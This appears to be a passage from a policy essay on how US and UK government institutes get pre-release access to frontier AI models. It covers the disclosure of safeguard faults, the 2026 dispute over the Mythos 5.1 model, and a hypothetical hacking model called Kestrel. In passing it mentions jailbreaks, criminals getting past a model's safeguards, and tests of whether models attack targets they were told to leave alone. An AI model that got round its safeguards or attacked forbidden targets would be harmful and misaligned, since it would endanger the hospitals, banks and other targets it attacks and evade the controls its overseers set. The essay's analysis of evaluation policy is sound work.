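Another compromise is to publish different results at different times. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately and publish after the repair, or after a fixed period such as 90 days if no repair comes. That practice would suit faults in a model's safeguards but not capability results, because defenders need a warning while they can still use it. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows by about three-quarters in 90 days, so by the time a score was published, other models would probably have overtaken the one tested. A sensible policy would be to publish capability scores at release and safeguard faults after repair.

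The best available check on the remaining secrets is probably a small group of outsiders with security clearance, such as congressional staff and an inspector general, who could read everything and report publicly on whether officials had followed their own rules. The public would still have to trust this group, but its members would have less to gain from a good result than the officials who run the tests.

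### The "US first" request

Britain's institute publishes more about American models than CAISI does, so Americans stood to lose information about those models when their government interrupted the institute's access in September 2026.

Anthropic left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time when it withheld Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which made the decision seem like the company's own. But Anthropic's announcement hinted that the US government might be involved, saying the company was coordinating with it to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

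Later that month Kelly reported that Anthropic had held back a second model. Stan writes that the White House had asked for American agencies to test first, but that this became public only on 24 September, in a Politico story that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg the next day. The secret rules directly harmed the developer, because for about two weeks readers blamed it for avoiding a safety test when its own government had probably asked it to.

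An American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But British testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, so if the policy already existed then, it did not stop them from testing before launch. The two accounts could both be true if American agencies had previously started before the British, and in September developers stopped leaving the British any time before launch.

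The official's stated reason, securing American systems first, is somewhat persuasive. A government that learns of a dangerous ability will want to repair its own networks before more people have the model, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. American officials could also have cited the British institute's accident during a hacking exercise in July. They might also have worried that the institute would share the model with British intelligence, which has reportedly used the institute to get access to Mythos. No official has publicly raised either concern, and neither would explain why the British had to wait until after release, when far more people would have the model anyway.

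The British government responded by lobbying. Butcher, summarising reports in the Telegraph and the Guardian, credits the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with privately persuading the administration. The access restored in October covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's story, but it lasted at least 32 days if counted from the first reports about Mythos 5.1.

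Britain still pressed for AI regulation after winning back access. Narayan planned a speech for 12 October arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He was also expected to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Burnham had already told the United Nations that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. The American position had also moved slightly. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

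It is still unclear what the reversal changed. In an article of 13 October, Conner called it an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the White House may only have waived the rule this time and could apply it again to the next model. To find out, British officials would need to read the seven pages that Protect Democracy is suing to obtain.

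### What agreements between institutes are worth

The request was hard to reconcile with the technology memorandum that the two governments had signed a year earlier, which promised a partnership between CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The two institutes have shared methods since 2024, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. But a promise that the institutes will work together doesn't oblige either government to let companies share their models with the other. The request also came from the White House, which CAISI could not have overruled.

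Wider cooperation has the same weakness. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American bodies had. The new name fits, since such a network can do measurement fairly well. Its members can compare methods and agree on how to report scores, so that results from different countries are comparable. But they cannot give one another access to a model that a company has shared with only one of them.

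Britain's agreement with Australia has the same limit. The two governments can pool staff and findings, and each may learn of a danger sooner than it would alone. But neither can offer the other an unreleased American model, because the American developers decide who gets access and take the US government's views into account.

Chinese open-weight models are much easier for allies to test. Japan's institute examined GLM-5.3 without needing anyone's permission. If Washington restricted access to American models again, allied governments' best independent evidence would be about Chinese models, and they would depend on American officials and companies for information about American ones. That would be at odds with the administration's wish for allies to trust and buy American AI.

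### What an ally loses by testing second

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary hacking model, gives it to American agencies for 30 days and plans to launch it on day 31. British testers need two working weeks, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. If they have to wait for the Americans to finish, the developer must either postpone the launch by two weeks or launch before the British have tested the model. A company with close rivals will usually launch, so agencies that test second tend to do so after release.

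The British would then lose most of their influence over the product. If they report a jailbreak before launch, the developer can fix it in private. After launch, anyone else who finds the jailbreak can use it, and the developer has to repair a service that customers are using.

Britain would also have less time to prepare its defences. The institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking. Testers who get Kestrel a month before launch therefore have five to eight months before anyone can download something similar. Losing one of those months is a manageable setback. The loss matters much more if criminals get past Kestrel's safeguards on launch day, because the month before launch is then the only warning British banks and hospitals could have had.

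American tests would not replace British ones, even if the United States shared every result. The classified American benchmark covers hacking, while the British institute also tests biology, chemistry and whether models attack targets they have been told to leave alone. If the British institute tests a model late, some of these dangers may go unchecked by any government before release, and American users would be exposed to them too.

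*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a reason not to exaggerate the loss. It warns that concentrating on frontier models can distract governments from basic security, such as proper login controls, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. A hospital with weak passwords is in danger whichever country tests Kestrel first, and Britain can fix such weaknesses without anyone's permission. But the institute's early results help officials decide which repairs are urgent, so testing and basic security are not really alternatives.

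The United States could keep its head start without much disadvantage to Britain. American agencies might spend the first week testing alone, looking for urgent threats to their own networks, and then finish their tests while the British begin. Both teams would be done before a launch on the thirty-first day, and the developer would get two sets of findings to act on. The British would have to accept strict limits on who could use the model, including limits on their own intelligence agencies. The Americans would have to put the arrangement in writing so that a later request could not quietly undo it.
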